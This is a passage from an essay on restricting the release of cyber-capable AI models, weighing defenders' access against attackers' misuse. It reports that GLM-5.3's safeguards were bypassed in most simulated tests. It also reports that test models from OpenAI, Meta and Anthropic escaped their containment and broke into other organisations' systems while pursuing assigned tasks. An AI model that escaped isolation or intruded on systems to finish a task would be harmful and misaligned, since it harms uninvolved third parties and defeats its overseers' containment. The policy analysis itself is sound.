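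Excluding Chinese companies also endangers people outside China. Lenovo computers and TP-Link routers are common in Western homes and offices, and a flaw that their makers miss puts their users at risk. According to Mosk, the flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploit are mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers combine into large networks of infected devices. Attackers can then use these networks against anyone. A developer still has a good reason not to give Chinese companies the model directly, because their government could demand access to it. The developer could instead scan their products and send them the results, although Chinese law would require the companies to report the flaws to the government within two days.

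### Should every defender get the model?

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not control them. The short head start is another reason for wide release, because a defender who waits six months for access gets almost no benefit if attackers will have a similar model within about seven.

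An incident in July also supports it. When OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face fended them off with the help of open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A defender with its own copy of a model can use it during a break-in without waiting for approval or risking that a classifier will mistake its questions for an attack.

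A developer can't release a model to every defender without also releasing it to attackers. Z.ai took this risk seriously enough to give partners a two-week head start. It also added safeguards to GLM-5.3, but in simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past them 64 to 100 percent of the time.

Attackers can also use an open model on flaws that defenders have already fixed. Mozilla publishes the corrected code for Firefox some time before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use this gap to attack six recent versions of the browser, with about $1,000 of computing. A malicious web page could then read files on a visitor's computer. Every fix from Glasswing could give attackers a similar opportunity, so finding more flaws makes it more urgent to deliver updates quickly.

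Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes further, claiming that freely available models are already so useful to attackers that withholding Mythos hardly matters. This was premature in the summer. It cites an evaluation of an older Kimi model, and even Kimi K3 could not write a single complete exploit on a test where the best closed models managed about half. The claim is much more convincing for the Mythos models now that Kimi K3.1 Pro is available, but it doesn't apply to Astra, which can do things that no open model can.

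A restriction should therefore have an end date, or at least a condition for ending it. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, a determined attacker will use that instead, and the restriction will mostly stop honest people. Three simulated networks are too few to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 at everything. If tests of exploit writing give the same result, Anthropic will have little reason to keep small security firms waiting for Mythos 5. Until then, people who can't have the model can get much of the benefit, at a lower risk, by having their software scanned for them.

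### What withholding does not prevent

Attackers were using AI before any developer withheld a Mythos-class model. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the practical work and that a small number of the attempts succeeded. The group used a commercial product and exploited familiar weaknesses, so withholding a later, stronger model from the public would not have protected those victims.

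Withholding a model from the public also doesn't protect outsiders from the developer's own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got out of an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated and reached the production systems that serve Hugging Face's customers. In August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations' systems during badly configured tests. None of the victims had agreed to take part.

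Many news reports said that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski reject this description because the models were pursuing their assigned task, and people had decided to reduce the safeguards and rely on the isolation. That is a fair account of who was responsible, but a system that breaks into another company to finish a test is dangerous even if causing harm was not its goal. Either way, the remedy is better containment, which a company needs from the first day of testing.

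A restricted release may even increase this risk. A company that withholds a model for months will probably keep using it internally, often with fewer safeguards than it would apply for customers. The most dangerous version of a model is therefore usually an internal one that the company never releases to the public.

A developer could go further and permanently restrict its strongest models to internal use. That would stop customers from misusing them. But other companies would still be exposed to accidents during the developer's tests, as Hugging Face was, and their security teams could not use the models to find flaws in their own systems.
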